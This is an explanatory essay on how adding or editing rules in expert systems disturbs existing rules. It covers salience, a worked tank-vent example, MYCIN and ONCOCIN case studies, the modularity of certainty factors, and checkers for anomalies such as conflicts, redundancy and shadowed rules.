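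Another option is to keep the declarations in a separate list and let a program generate the conditions from it after each change. Ripple-down rules, a method for building large rule bases, attach each exception directly to the rule it corrects. Both approaches leave the text of the old rules unchanged. But whoever writes "R3-tank defeats R1-tank" must know that R1-tank is the rule to defeat and that no other rule opens the vent.

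## Predicting which existing rules a new rule will disturb

Early writers on expert systems often said that a new rule should rarely disturb existing ones, because rules are modular. Davis and King call a program highly modular if a programmer can add, delete or replace any part of it "with no unanticipated change to other functional units". They argue that rule systems come close to this because no rule calls another. In a language like ALGOL, a new procedure does nothing until someone edits the program to call it, and deleting a procedure usually cripples the program. A new rule needs no such edit, since the engine can fire it whenever its conditions hold. They suggest testing a system's modularity by removing rules one after another, and say that many systems will go on behaving reasonably. They expect expert systems to tolerate more removals than rule-based models of human thought, because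 the rules of an expert system often overlap.

The argument shows that people can add a rule without editing the others, but not that the others will behave as they did before, which the definition requires. Davis and King acknowledge part of this gap. They write that, outside the simplest systems, whoever writes a rule must also make sure that the engine invokes it properly. This is trivial in a backward-chaining system like MYCIN, but can take substantial work in a forward-chaining system with complex conflict resolution, such as OPS5 or CLIPS.

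One example is a five-rule program by Waterman that adds two single-digit numbers. The program starts with no rules for which digit follows which. Its fifth rule works this out from an ordered list of digits, removing one digit each time it fires, and stores each result as a new rule. The engine tries the rules from the top. If someone moved the fifth rule to the top, the program would not add at all, because that rule matches as long as two digits are left on the list. If the program stored the new rules below the third rule, older rules would mask them and they would have no effect.

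Rules can be independent of their order if each one states all its conditions, but a new rule can still overlap with them. *KR & R*, a set of lecture slides (Brachman and Levesque, 2005), lists independence among the claimed advantages of rules and shows a rule set for the number of days in a year. One rule gives 366 days to years divisible by 400. Another gives 365 to years divisible by 100 but not by 400, and two more cover the remaining years in the same style. Exactly one of the four matches any year, so nobody has to rank them. If a calendar reform took the leap day away from years divisible by 4000, a new rule for these years and the rule for multiples of 400 would both match the year 4000. Someone would then have to edit the old rule or rank the two.

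### How an addition changes old behaviour

A new rule can stop an old one from firing by adding a fact. Davis (1979), in *Interactive Transfer of Expertise*, prints a session in which this happened in MYCIN. He had written a program called TEIRESIAS to help medical experts find and repair gaps in MYCIN's rules, and for the demonstration he deleted a rule so that an expert could put it back. MYCIN then named *E. coli* and *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* as the likely causes of one patient's infection. The expert replied that *Pseudomonas* was wrong and that *Klebsiella* and *Proteus* were missing. The session went as follows:

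1. TEIRESIAS traced *Pseudomonas* to Rule 184. One of this rule's conditions is that the category of the organism is not known.
2. No rule had managed to establish the category, so Rule 184 had fired.
3. The expert added Rule 383, which concludes under certain conditions that the category is Enterobacteriaceae, a family of bacteria.
4. TEIRESIAS ran the case again. The category was now known, so Rule 184 failed. Another old rule, which needed the category and had failed before, now succeeded and added *Klebsiella* and *Proteus*.

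Adding Rule 383 corrected all three errors. But the rule refers to neither of the old rules whose behaviour it changed, and a mistaken rule about the category could have changed them just as easily. A condition such as "the category is not known" makes a rule a fallback, and any rule added later that supplies the missing fact will stop it from firing.

MYCIN has other fallbacks of this kind. *The Epistemology of A Rule-Based Expert System* (Clancey, 1981) describes a rule for guessing how an organism responds to oxygen if nothing else has settled the question and the culture is more than two days old. MYCIN tries this rule only after all the others on the subject, so its author didn't have to write a long list of conditions to exclude the cases they cover. But the guess therefore depends on all those other rules, including any added later.

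A new rule can also remove a fact that an old one needs. Suppose someone wants the tank's reports to use kilopascals, and adds a rule with salience 50 that replaces any pressure reading in bar with the same reading in kilopascals. The tank is at 9 bar and the vapour is toxic.

1. The new rule, R1-tank and R2-tank all match. The new rule fires first, deletes "9 bar" and adds "900 kilopascals".
2. R1-tank tests for a reading in bar, so its match leaves the conflict set.
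3. R2-tank fires and closes the vent.

With a salience below 20, the new rule would have done no harm in this case, because R1-tank would already have opened the vent.

Suppose a colleague notices that R1-tank has stopped working and adds a rule, also with salience 50, that converts kilopascals back to bar. This creates a loop. The first conversion rule turns 9 bar into 900 kilopascals, the second turns 900 kilopascals into 9 bar, and the first matches again. Each firing creates a new fact with a new time tag, so refraction doesn't stop either rule. R1-tank matches every time the reading is in bar, but it never fires, because the first conversion rule has higher salience. Both conversions are correct, and either rule alone would stop after a single firing. It would have been safer for the first rule to add the reading in kilopascals and keep the one in bar.

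Editing an old rule can also do harm, because under specificity an added condition raises the rule's priority. Suppose the tank rules have equal salience and both require that there is no vent command yet. R1-tank also requires a pressure above 8 bar and a working gauge, and R2-tank also requires toxic vapour. At 9 bar, with a working gauge and toxic vapour, R1-tank fires first and opens the vent, because it has three conditions and R2-tank has two.

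The vapour sensor then gives several false alarms just after it is switched on. To make R2-tank fire less often, its author adds two conditions, that the sensor is working and that it has warmed up, bringing the total to four. Once the sensor is warm, both rules still match at 9 bar, but R2-tank now fires first and the vent stays shut.

### A number chosen for sequence

Salience can cause the same kind of accident. Go back to the two repaired tank rules, with salience 30 for R1-tank and 20 for R2-tank, and leave out the exception for workers. The third rule is now about inspections:

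- R3-tank (salience 40): if an inspection is due and there is no vent command yet, set the vent command to closed.

Another rule, with salience 35, calls the inspectors in whenever an inspection is due. The author of R3-tank wanted the vent to be shut before that happened, so R3-tank had to run early, and 40 was the next round number above 35. At normal pressure the rule works as intended. But suppose an inspection falls due while the tank is at 9 bar:

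1. R1-tank, R3-tank and the rule that calls the inspectors all match.
2. R3-tank has the highest salience, so it fires first and closes the vent.
3. There is now a vent command, so R1-tank's match leaves the conflict set.
4. The rule with salience 35 fires. The run ends with the vent shut, the tank at 9 bar and the inspectors on their way.

The author chose 40 to control firing order, but the first vent rule to fire overrides the rest, so choosing 40 also gave inspections priority over burst prevention. The text of R3-tank mentions neither pressure nor R1-tank.

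No other salience would work for R3-tank either, because it must be above 35 to fire before the call to the inspectors and below 30 to let R1-tank fire first at high pressure. The author could instead keep the 40 and add the condition that the pressure is not above 8 bar. R1-tank would then open the vent at 9 bar, but the rule that calls the inspectors would still fire before R1-tank, so they would arrive at a venting tank. The calling rule depended on R3-tank having closed the vent, an example of the implicit context that Davis and King describe. It needs its own condition, that the vent command is "closed". With both conditions in place, the rules work in the right order whatever the salience of R3-tank and the calling rule.

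Numbers like these are also hard to interpret later. Clancey's example is MOLGEN, a program that planned experiments in molecular genetics. Stefik, who wrote it, gave its planning operations numerical priorities that together encoded a strategy of looking for differences first, using them to sketch a plan, and then refining the plan. But a program that tried to explain MOLGEN's behaviour could only have reported that one task came before another because it had a higher number.

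### Strategy that no rule states

Clancey found the same problem in MYCIN's rules, where it didn't depend on priority numbers. He was building GUIDON, a program to teach medical students using MYCIN's knowledge, and had expected to rely on MYCIN's ability to explain itself. But when a user asked "why?", MYCIN could only show the rule that needed the answer. It could not justify the rule or say why it was pursuing one question before another. Clancey therefore went through the rules to find out what each condition was for. One of his examples is Rule 535, which applies if:

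1. the infection that requires therapy is meningitis,
2. only circumstantial evidence is available,
3. the meningitis is bacterial,
4. the patient is over 17 years old, and
5. the patient is an alcoholic.

The rule then gives some support to two organisms as the cause, *Diplococcus pneumoniae* (0.3 on MYCIN's scale) and *E. coli* (0.2).

MYCIN chains backward and evaluates a rule's conditions one at a time, from first to last, so their order matters even though it would not in logic. The first three conditions make it determine whether the patient has meningitis, and whether the meningitis is bacterial, before it checks for particular bacteria. Forty rules follow this pattern. Together they make MYCIN work from broad diagnoses to narrow ones, a strategy that doctors would recognise but that is not written in any rule.

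The fourth condition, on age, is there instead to spare MYCIN a pointless question, since children are assumed not to be alcoholics. Only the fifth condition, alcoholism, gives a medical reason for the rule's conclusion. Alcoholics may breathe organisms from the mouth and throat into their lungs, and their resistance to infection is low. The rule includes neither this explanation nor the assumption about children.

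A maintainer who didn't know these purposes could do damage while tidying up the rule. Deleting the age condition would make almost no difference to the diagnoses, but MYCIN might ask whether a toddler drinks alcohol. Moving the fifth condition to the top would leave the logic intact, but if Rule 535 were the first of the 40 that MYCIN tried, it would ask about alcohol before it had settled whether the meningitis was bacterial.

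The order of the rules themselves, by contrast, had no medical meaning. MYCIN tried the rules for each goal in numerical order, so it asked about alcoholism (Rule 535) before steroids (Rule 543). A maintainer who watched a consultation would see one sequence of questions and could not tell from it which parts of the order the doctors had intended.

A new rule can also disturb old ones if the meaning of a fact they share changes. In MYCIN, "significant" came to cover both evidence of infection and cultures free of contamination. Clancey says that this vagueness doesn't affect correct performance as long as rule authors link their data to the conclusion they want to influence, but that it makes rules hard to understand and modify. For instance, someone might add a rule that marks an uncontaminated culture as significant, and an old rule might then treat that as evidence of infection.

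The reasons behind a rule also matter when someone writes an exception to it. MYCIN had a rule against giving tetracycline to children under 8. The rule leaves out the reason, which is that the drug settles in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth. A doctor who knows this can still choose tetracycline if the infection might kill the child. A maintainer who sees only the rule can't tell whether it protects the child's life or teeth, so they can't judge which new rules should override it.

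Clancey later rebuilt MYCIN's rules as a new system, NEOMYCIN, with the strategy written out separately. Working out what the old rules were doing took many hours of consultation with the people who wrote them. He doesn't report any edits that went wrong or count maintainers' mistakes, so his study can't show how often missing reasons lead to errors. He also thinks the simple, uniform rules may have been an important asset, because they let the team build and test MYCIN quickly when little was known about how to represent medical reasoning.

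### Two kinds of modularity

*The Myth of Modularity in Rule-Based Systems* (Heckerman and Horvitz, 2013), written for a 1986 workshop, points out that the usual claim of modularity combines two properties. Rules are syntactically modular if people can add or delete some of them without editing the rest. They are semantically modular if such changes don't affect whether the remaining rules are valid. Rule systems are syntactically modular by design, but Heckerman and Horvitz argue that systems with uncertain rules are almost never semantically modular.

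They test this on certainty factors, MYCIN's numbers from -1 to 1. A rule's certainty factor represents how much the evidence should change belief in the conclusion. The right number may depend on what is already known, so they write it as CF(H, E, e), where H is the hypothesis, E the new evidence and e the earlier information. MYCIN stores only one number for each rule. That number can be right in every situation only if

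CF(H, E, e) = CF(H, E, ∅) for every e,

where ∅ means that there is no earlier information. This equation is their definition of semantic modularity.

A certainty factor (CF) can be calculated from the likelihood ratio, λ, which is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. One conversion that fits MYCIN's way of combining evidence is CF = (λ - 1)/λ when λ is at least 1, and CF = λ - 1 when it is at most 1. Evidence that is equally likely either way has λ = 1 and a certainty factor of 0.

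Their example has three urns. Urn 1 contains equal numbers of black and white balls, urn 2 only white balls, and urn 3 only black balls. Someone receives one urn at random, draws a ball, looks at it and puts it back. The rule is "if the ball is black, the urn is urn 1", and its author has to give it a certainty factor.

Suppose the first ball is black. If the urn is urn 1, the probability of drawing a black ball was 1/2. If it is not urn 1, it is equally likely to be urn 2, which never gives a black ball, or urn 3, which always does, so the probability is again 1/2. The black ball therefore doesn't change the probability that this is urn 1, so λ is 1 and the certainty factor is 0.

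Suppose instead that the first ball is white and the second is black. The white ball rules out urn 3, so the only alternative to urn 1 is urn 2, where the probability of a black ball is 0. The likelihood ratio is therefore infinite and the certainty factor is 1. The probability of urn 1 is one third just before the black ball appears in both cases, but the black ball leaves it unchanged in the first case and raises it to 1 in the second.

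The same rule therefore needs the number 0 in one case and 1 in the other. Choosing 0 would have been right when there was no rule about white balls. Adding a rule for white balls makes 0 wrong in some cases, even though the old rule hasn't changed.

With only two urns, a fixed certainty factor can work. Suppose the first urn holds one white ball and two black ones, and the second holds two white and one black. Drawing a white ball, with replacement, always has a certainty factor of -0.5 for the first urn, because "not the first urn" always means the second. With three urns, "not the first urn" could mean either of the other two, and each draw can change their relative probabilities. Heckerman and Horvitz state the general result that a fixed number is right only if the pieces of evidence are independent of one another both when the hypothesis is true and when it is false. With more than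 two competing hypotheses, as when a doctor has to choose among a dozen bacteria, this condition cannot hold if several pieces of evidence each change the probabilities.

Fixed numbers also fail, in most circumstances, when one piece of evidence bears on two hypotheses. In an example that Heckerman and Horvitz take from Kim and Pearl, Mr. Holmes hears from his neighbour that his burglar alarm has gone off, which suggests a burglary. Then he hears on the radio that there has been an earthquake, which could also have set off the alarm, so the alarm is now weaker evidence of a burglary. A rule from "alarm" to "burglary" can't have one number that is correct both before and after the radio report.

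Heckerman and Horvitz accept that purely deductive rules don't have this problem. For example, if two lines are parallel, they don't intersect, and no additional rule can change that. Heckerman and Horvitz consider deductive rules modular in both senses, except when a new rule contradicts an old one.

This concession doesn't extend to the tank, although its rules contain no uncertainty. R1-tank is an instruction to open the vent, and an instruction can't stay true as a theorem does. Contradictions, which Heckerman and Horvitz set aside as a special case, are also normal when several rules control one vent. Deduction only adds conclusions, but rules in an engine like OPS5 can also delete facts or require a fact to be absent, so adding a fact can stop an old rule from firing. The concession applies only to rule sets without any of these features.

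For uncertain knowledge, they recommend influence diagrams, in which arrows show which facts affect the probabilities of which others. Someone who adds a fact has to draw its arrows and then reassess only the facts whose incoming arrows have changed. If Mr. Holmes remembers that it is 1 April and that he played a prank on his neighbour last year, he adds "April Fools" to the diagram, with an arrow to "phone call". He then has to reconsider the probability of the phone call, but not those of the alarm, the burglary or the earthquake.

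### Drawing which rules feed which

Maintainers of ordinary rules would like a similar list, but TEIRESIAS didn't provide one. It reran the current case after each addition, and Davis explains that a program could work out the effect of a single new rule directly only in rare cases. Rerunning the case was easy because MYCIN had saved the user's answers. But this only showed how the new rule affected one patient, and a maintainer also needs to know how it affects the others.

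Lindenmayer, Vick and Rosenthal (1987), in *Maintaining an Expert System for the Hubble Space Telescope Ground Support*, propose a way to find which rules a new one could disturb before running anything. They worked on Transformation, an OPS5 system that turned astronomers' descriptions of their observing programs into the detailed parameters needed to schedule the telescope. It went into operation in December 1985. Eight months later, its main designer handed it over to a programmer who had been little involved in the project.

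The rules were grouped into files by task, with all the rules for merging exposures in one file, for example. This gave the new maintainer rules to copy from and made faults easier to find, but it didn't show what else a new merging rule might affect.

Their method uses a diagram of the whole rule set:

1. For each rule, list the facts it tests and the facts it adds or removes. Changing a fact counts as removing the old version and adding a new one.
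2. Draw an arrow from one rule to another if the first can add a fact that meets a condition of the second. The first rule then feeds the second. Two patterns match if they describe the same class of fact and no attribute has one fixed value in the first and a different fixed value in the second.
3. Draw the new rule and its arrows. If it adds a fact, it may directly affect all the rules it feeds. If it removes a fact, it may affect all the rules that share a feeder with it, because they may need the fact it takes away. If it changes a fact, combine the two groups.
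4. Divide the number of arrows by n², where n is the number of rules. This is the coupling ratio. At 1, any rule could interfere with any other, and the lower the ratio, the more local the effect of a typical rule.

In the paper's example, relabeled here with letters, rule A adds a fact that rules B and C use, and rule F adds a fact that rules C, D and E use. A new rule that removes both facts may directly affect B, C, D and E. It doesn't affect A or F, because it can remove their facts only after they have fired.

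For the tank with R3-tank as its author first wrote it, the lists from the first step are short:

| Rule | Tests | Writes |
|---|---|---|
| R1-tank | Pressure; no vent command | Vent command: open |
| R2-tank | Vapour; no vent command | Vent command: closed |
| R3-tank | Inspection; no vent command | Vent command: closed |
| Rule that calls the inspectors | Inspection | Nothing |

Lindenmayer and colleagues don't discuss conditions that require a fact to be absent. These conditions need arrows too, because adding the fact can stop a rule from firing. Each of the three vent rules then feeds all three, including itself, which gives 9 arrows out of a possible 16, a ratio of 0.56.

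Drawing this diagram before adding R3-tank would have shown that R1-tank and R2-tank were the old rules at risk. R2-tank doesn't conflict with R3-tank, because both close the vent. R1-tank opens it, so the next question would have been what happens if an inspection falls due while the pressure is above 8 bar. The diagram isn't enough to settle this, because it shows which rules might interact on some set of facts, not which ones will in a given run. But it would have drawn attention to the possible conflict between R1-tank and R3-tank.

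The diagram has no arrow from R3-tank to the rule that calls the inspectors, although that rule worked correctly only if R3-tank fired first. Only the salience numbers encoded this dependency. In the repaired version, the rule tests for a closed vent, so R2-tank and R3-tank both have arrows to it. The total is now 11 arrows, and the ratio rises to 0.69. The rule set is safer, but its coupling looks worse because the diagram now shows a dependency that was hidden. A low ratio is therefore reassuring only if the rules don't depend on salience or file order.

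The method can also miss a disturbance when a fact comes from outside the rule set. The rule that replaced bar with kilopascals, for example, removes a pressure reading that no rule adds, so it shares no feeder with R1-tank. Treating the program that supplies the readings as another rule in the diagram solves this.

The method lists only direct effects. In the MYCIN session, Rule 383 changed whether two other rules succeeded, and their conclusions then changed the list of organisms that MYCIN would choose drugs for. A maintainer can find such indirect effects by following the arrows further, but the list of rules at risk may soon include much of the system. That list also does not show which results will change. To find that out, the maintainer has to compare the old and new versions.

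Jacob and Froscher (1990), in *A software engineering methodology for rule-based systems*, suggest dividing the rules into groups automatically and concentrating on the facts that carry information between groups. Lindenmayer and colleagues saw merit in an earlier version of this idea but objected that the measure of how closely two rules are related was rather arbitrary, that the method might produce many groups, and that subtle interactions could remain within or between groups. Their own diagram avoids the first two problems because it doesn't divide the rules.

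A person can draw the diagram for four rules, but not for hundreds. R1's 772 rules would have required 595,984 comparisons, counting both directions and each rule with itself. Lindenmayer and colleagues expected a program for this to be fairly straightforward to write in Lisp, but they had not built it by May 1987, the date on their paper. They therefore give no coupling ratio for Transformation and no evidence that the list of rules at risk would be short enough to help its maintainer.

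## Checking a rule set for conflicts, gaps and rules that can never fire

Several groups had written programs to compare rules before Lindenmayer and colleagues proposed their diagram. These programs, usually called checkers, read a rule set without running it and report anomalies, which are patterns that often accompany mistakes. One example is two rules that draw opposite conclusions from the same facts. A checker needs no test cases, so people can use it on an unfinished rule set or right after a change.

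An anomaly can be a symptom of an error but doesn't prove that there is one. O'Keefe and O'Leary (1993), in *Expert system verification and validation*, define an anomaly as "an abuse or unusual use of the knowledge representation scheme" and point out that the author may have intended it. Errors can also exist without any anomaly. For example, typing 80 bar instead of 8 in R1-tank introduces an error but no new anomaly.

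### The standard anomalies

| Anomaly | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict | Two rules can match in the same situation and give contradictory results | At 9 bar with toxic vapour, R1-tank opens the vent and R2-tank closes it |
| Redundancy | Two rules match in the same situations and give the same result | Someone enters R2-tank twice |
| Subsumption | Two rules give the same result, but one has extra conditions, so the other matches whenever it does | Another rule opens the vent above 8 bar if the gauge is working |
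| Circularity | A chain of rules leads back to its own start | One rule converts bar to kilopascals and another converts kilopascals to bar |
| Missing rule | A situation calls for a result, but no rule gives one | No rule covers a failed pressure gauge |
| Unreachable condition | No input and no rule can ever satisfy a condition | A rule tests for "vapor", but every reading says "vapour" |
| Dead end | A rule's result is neither an output of the system nor a condition of another rule | A rule sets the "vent comand", which nothing reads |

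Names for the last two vary. Some checkers report an unreachable condition as a "dead end" and a result that nothing uses as an "unreachable conclusion".

The same anomaly can result from a fault in either of two rules. In the subsumption example, the rule about the working gauge may be superfluous because R1-tank already opens the vent above 8 bar. Or R1-tank may be wrong because it should also require a working gauge, in which case deleting the gauge rule would remove the correct one. Preece, Shinghal and Batarekh (1992), in *Principles and practice in verifying rule-based systems*, warn that a rule can look redundant because a condition is missing from another rule.

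The harm a duplicate rule does depends on the engine. If the first rule to succeed prevents the others from firing, a duplicate has no effect until someone edits one copy but not the other. In a system with certainty factors, like MYCIN, both copies fire, so the same evidence raises the certainty of the conclusion twice.

### The ONCOCIN tables

ONCOCIN advised doctors at Stanford's cancer clinic on patients in trials of experimental treatments. Its rules set drug doses and other values, and each rule names the drugs or treatments it covers. Once a rule has set a value, ONCOCIN tries no other rules for that value, much as the tank's rules stop once there is a vent command. In 1982, Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe, in *An Approach to Verifying Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based Expert System*, described a checker for these rules. It works as follows:

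1. Put all the rules that set the same value for the same drug and treatment into one group.
2. List every fact that the conditions in the group mention.
3. Make a table of all combinations of those facts. For a number, use only the values that the rules mention, plus "other".
4. Next to each combination, write the rules that match and the values they give.
5. Report a conflict where matching rules give different values, a redundancy where they give the same value, and a missing rule where nothing matches.

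In their example, someone has added one rule and deleted another, and the program checks the seven rules that set the dose of the drug Cytoxan in a treatment called CVP. The rules test three facts with two possible values each, so there are eight combinations:

| Blood counts call for a lower dose | First cycle of treatment | First cycle since radiation | Matching rules | Report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
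| no | yes | yes | 80, 76 (default) | |
| yes | yes | yes | 667, 67 | redundancy |
| no | yes | no | 76 (default) | |
| yes | yes | no | none | missing rule |
| no | no | yes | 82, 76 (default) | |
| yes | no | yes | 600, 69 | conflict |
| no | no | no | 76 (default) | |
| yes | no | no | none | missing rule |

Rules 80 and 76 give different doses, but the checker reports no conflict between them because it takes into account the order in which ONCOCIN tries rules. Rule 76 is a default rule, and ONCOCIN tries default rules only after all the normal ones have failed.

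Rules 600 and 69 conflict. Both start from 250 mg per square metre or the previous dose, whichever is smaller, but only Rule 69 then reduces it because of the blood counts. Rule 600 gives the same dose as Rule 82, which applies when the counts are fine, so Rule 600 is probably the wrong one. The table can't show which rule is wrong, so an expert has to decide. For a missing rule, the program prints a draft with the conditions filled in and the dose left blank. Both gaps here concern patients whose blood counts call for a lower dose, and ONCOCIN would have no dose to recommend for them.

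The team ran the checker regularly while building ONCOCIN. *Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based System*, a later version of the paper, reports that the checker suggested rules the cancer specialist had overlooked. It also found conflicts and redundancies, usually because someone had entered the wrong drug or treatment for a rule, which put the rule in the wrong table. One proposed rule had conditions that made no sense together, and the discussion that followed showed that several yes-or-no facts would be clearer as values of a single fact. Specialists and programmers found the tables much easier to read than a list of rules. The paper gives no counts of faults or false alarms.

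The method's weakness is the size of the tables. A group of rules that tests 49 facts with three values each has 3⁴⁹ combinations, or about 2.4 × 10²³. ONCOCIN's tables stayed small because its rules fell into small groups, but not every rule set divides this way. Preece and his co-authors had two rule sets, of about 150 and 500 rules, in which over 90% of the rules set the same value.

### What CHECK added

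Nguyen, Perkins and colleagues (1985), in *Checking an Expert Systems Knowledge Base for Consistency and Completeness*, presented CHECK, a program from the aerospace company Lockheed. CHECK compares rules in pairs and stores the results in three grids, which Preece and colleagues describe:

- The if-if grid compares the two rules' conditions, and records whether they are the same, different or contradictory, or whether one set includes the other.
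- The then-then grid compares their conclusions in the same way.
- The then-if grid marks each case where one rule's conclusion is a condition of another.

Two rules are redundant if they have the same conditions and the same conclusions. If they have the same conclusions but one has all the other's conditions and more, the rule with more conditions is subsumed. A circular chain is a path through the then-if grid that returns to its starting point. The grid holds much the same information as the arrows in Lindenmayer and colleagues' diagram, and CHECK could already print such a grid as a chart, although for a different rule language.

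CHECK covers circularity, unreachable conditions and dead ends, three anomalies that the ONCOCIN checker did not look for. *Checking a Knowledge-Based System for Consistency and Completeness* (Nguyen, Perkins and colleagues, 1987) adds two more anomalies, unnecessary conditions and illegal values.

However, comparing conditions as they are written can miss an overlap. R1-tank tests the pressure and R2-tank tests the vapour, so the if-if grid would record their conditions as different and CHECK would report no conflict. The ONCOCIN method would make a row for high pressure with toxic vapour and find both rules in it. Unlike the ONCOCIN method, CHECK also did not search for missing combinations. Its check for what the 1985 paper called "missing rules" looked only for single values that no rule uses.

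### Following chains of rules

Some anomalies appear only when several rules act in sequence. Preece and colleagues illustrate this with rules about a university, three of which are:

- A university member who is enrolled is a student.
- A student without a bachelor's degree is an undergraduate.
- An enrolled person without a bachelor's degree is an undergraduate.

The rule about students is redundant, but comparing rules in pairs doesn't reveal this, because one rule tests for "student" and the other for "enrolled". KB-Reducer, which Allen Ginsberg developed at AT&T Bell Laboratories in 1987, finds the redundancy by tracing every conclusion back to the inputs. It starts with rules that test only inputs, then repeatedly moves on to the rules that depend on those already processed. For each conclusion it keeps a list, called a label, of the smallest sets of inputs that lead to it. In the rule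 about students, it replaces "student" with "member and enrolled", so the rule applies to enrolled members without a bachelor's degree. All of them also satisfy the rule about enrolled people.

KB-Reducer also uses labels to find conflicts. Suppose that under another rule, every university member who teaches counts as staff, and the user has declared that nobody can be both staff and student. KB-Reducer combines the labels of the two conclusions and reports that an enrolled member who teaches would be both staff and student. If the university employs its students as teaching assistants, the mistake is in the declaration rather than in the rules.

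KB-Reducer took 10 hours to check 570 rules on a 1980s workstation and generated 35,000 sets of inputs. In the worst case the number of sets is 3ⁿ for n inputs, because each input can be true, false or left out of a set. KB-Reducer also can't check a rule set for redundancy or conflict until someone has removed all circular chains.

COVER, a checker from Concordia University in Montreal, also looks for missing rules along chains. To limit the search, it combines only facts that existing rules connect, and it starts with small combinations so that once it finds a gap, it doesn't list every larger combination containing it. For a system with 144 rules and 49 three-valued facts, it generated about 11,000 combinations instead of 2.4 × 10²³. But it may miss a gap if no existing rule connects the facts involved, which can easily happen when someone has just added a new kind of fact.

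The time needed to find unreachable conditions and dead ends grows in proportion to the number of rules. The time needed to compare pairs of rules grows with the square of that number, and the time needed to follow chains can grow exponentially. Preece and colleagues suggest running the fastest checks after every few new rules and following chains only after major changes. Fixing conflicts between pairs before following chains also avoids repeated reports, because a conflicting pair at the end of several chains is reported once for every combination of chains that leads to it.

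### Exceptions and shadowed rules

ONCOCIN's checker distinguished default rules from other rules, but many later tools don't account for priority. Preece explains in *Validation of Knowledge-Based Systems* that KB-Reducer treats any rule as able to fire as soon as its conditions hold, with no conflict resolution. He considers anomaly checks not very effective for languages like OPS5, in which people often write rules as steps in a procedure.

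DMS1, a system that diagnosed faults for Bell Canada, has a rule for when four particular warning lamps are lit and a broader rule that needs only three of them. Both conclude that the diagnosis is finished, so COVER reported the narrower rule as subsumed. But the two rules give different advice, because the technician has to replace an extra set of cards at one of the terminals when the fourth lamp is lit. Preece and Shinghal explain in *Foundation and Application of Knowledge Base Verification* that the pair works correctly because the engine tries rules in file order and the narrower one comes first. Adding the condition "the fourth lamp is not lit" to the broader rule would have removed this dependence on order, but it would also have made the rules more complex, so the system stayed as it was.

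If a maintainer later swapped these two rules, technicians would never receive the advice about the extra cards. COVER's report would stay the same, because COVER doesn't take the order of the rules into account.

The same thing can happen in the tank. Take the two repaired rules, R1-tank and R2-tank, and leave out both versions of R3-tank. The owners install a scrubber, a device that cleans toxic vapour before releasing it, and someone adds a rule to use it:

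- R4-tank (salience 10): if the pressure is above 8 bar, the vapour is toxic and there is no vent command yet, set the vent command to scrubber.

R4-tank is a shadowed rule, one that can never take effect because a higher-ranked rule always acts first or overrides it. Whenever R4-tank matches, R1-tank matches too and fires first. R1-tank opens the vent to the air, R4-tank's match leaves the conflict set, and the scrubber stays idle. R4-tank looks harmless because it is narrow, has a low priority and includes the usual check for an existing command. Specificity would have put it ahead of R1-tank, but CLIPS uses specificity only to order rules of equal salience.

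| Pressure | Vapour | Matching rules, highest salience first | Vent command |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 bar or less | harmless | none | none |
| 8 bar or less | toxic | R2-tank | closed |
| above 8 bar | harmless | R1-tank | open |
| above 8 bar | toxic | R1-tank, R2-tank, R4-tank | open |

A checker that ignores salience can find three conflicts in the last row, one for each pair of rules. The designers intended the conflict between R1-tank and R2-tank, and the rules' salience numbers settle it. The conflict between R2-tank and R4-tank makes no difference, because R1-tank fires before either of them. Only the conflict between R1-tank and R4-tank reveals the mistake, and the checker's output doesn't distinguish it from the other two. A check for rules that can't fire also misses the mistake, because R4-tank's conditions can all be true at once.

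Raising R4-tank's salience to 40 lets it take effect. The checker still reports a conflict with R1-tank, but R4-tank is now a deliberate exception. When two rules conflict and one has all the other's conditions plus more, the narrower rule is an exception if it ranks higher and is shadowed if it ranks lower. A checker has to compare the rules' priorities to tell exceptions from shadowed rules.

The ONCOCIN method is easy to extend to detect shadowed rules. In each row, the checker marks the rule that fires first. A rule with no mark in any row is shadowed, as R4-tank is above. Marking the first rule works for the repaired rules because the first one to fire blocks the rest. In the tank's original rules, the last one to fire overwrote the others, so the checker would have to mark the last one instead. Under recency, there may be no fixed rule to mark, because which rule wins can depend on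 which reading arrived last.

Whether a reported cycle matters also depends on how the engine selects rules. Preece and colleagues write that circular chains never cause a problem in most OPS5-like systems, because refraction prevents loops. But rules that replace facts, such as the two that convert between bar and kilopascals, can still loop. A checker can find such a cycle, but showing that the rules eventually stop firing requires a proof of termination.

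### When no rule matches

No tank rule matches when the pressure is low and the vapour is harmless. Whether this is a gap depends on what the valve does without a command. If a spring closes it, the vent will be shut, which is fine at 7 bar. If the valve stays where the last command left it, a vent that opened at 9 bar will stay open as the pressure falls, and the tank will keep losing its contents. A checker can't determine this from the rules, because they don't describe the valve.

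The ONCOCIN checker assumes that every combination needs a rule, so it also reports combinations that can't occur. Suwa and colleagues' examples are pregnant men and alcoholic infants. COVER reported a missing rule in DMS1 for a case where a fuse has not blown but the user has replaced it anyway. This case never occurs, because DMS1 asks about replacing a fuse only if it has blown. Preece and Shinghal found that other reports of missing rules were for cases where the designers wanted the system to do nothing.

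When an empty row is intentional, someone should record the reason, or the checker will report the row again after every change. Suwa and colleagues recommend that a checker prompt the expert to explain why an apparent error is acceptable and use the explanation in later checks. The tank's designers could instead cover the empty row with a rule of salience 0 that sets the vent command to closed if there is no vent command yet.

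That rule has to have the lowest priority. Suppose they instead gave a salience of 25 to a rule that closes the vent at 8 bar or less. R1-tank would handle all pressures above 8 bar and the new rule would handle the rest, so R2-tank would never fire. Neither rule alone shadows R2-tank, so comparing rules in pairs would miss the problem. The vent would still behave correctly, but later edits to R2-tank would have no effect.

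### Whether checkers find real faults

Two early studies compared simple checkers with testing by hand. Kirani, Zualkernan and Tsai at the University of Minnesota put plausible faults into a 41-rule system for chip manufacturing. Manual testing was laborious but highly effective, and the consistency checker did poorly. Rushby and Crow at the research institute SRI studied a NASA system of about 100 rules that diagnosed faults in the Manned Maneuvering Unit, a jet-propelled backpack for astronauts. They found real faults in the system, but they hadn't planted any, so they couldn't measure what share of the faults each method missed.

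Preece, Talbot and Vignollet object in *Evaluation of Verification Tools for Knowledge-Based Systems* that these studies tested only weak checkers. The Minnesota checker could only compare pairs of rules for conflict and redundancy. The Minnesota system was also small enough for people to test exhaustively, which is rarely possible with a larger one, and the NASA system had a very simple structure.

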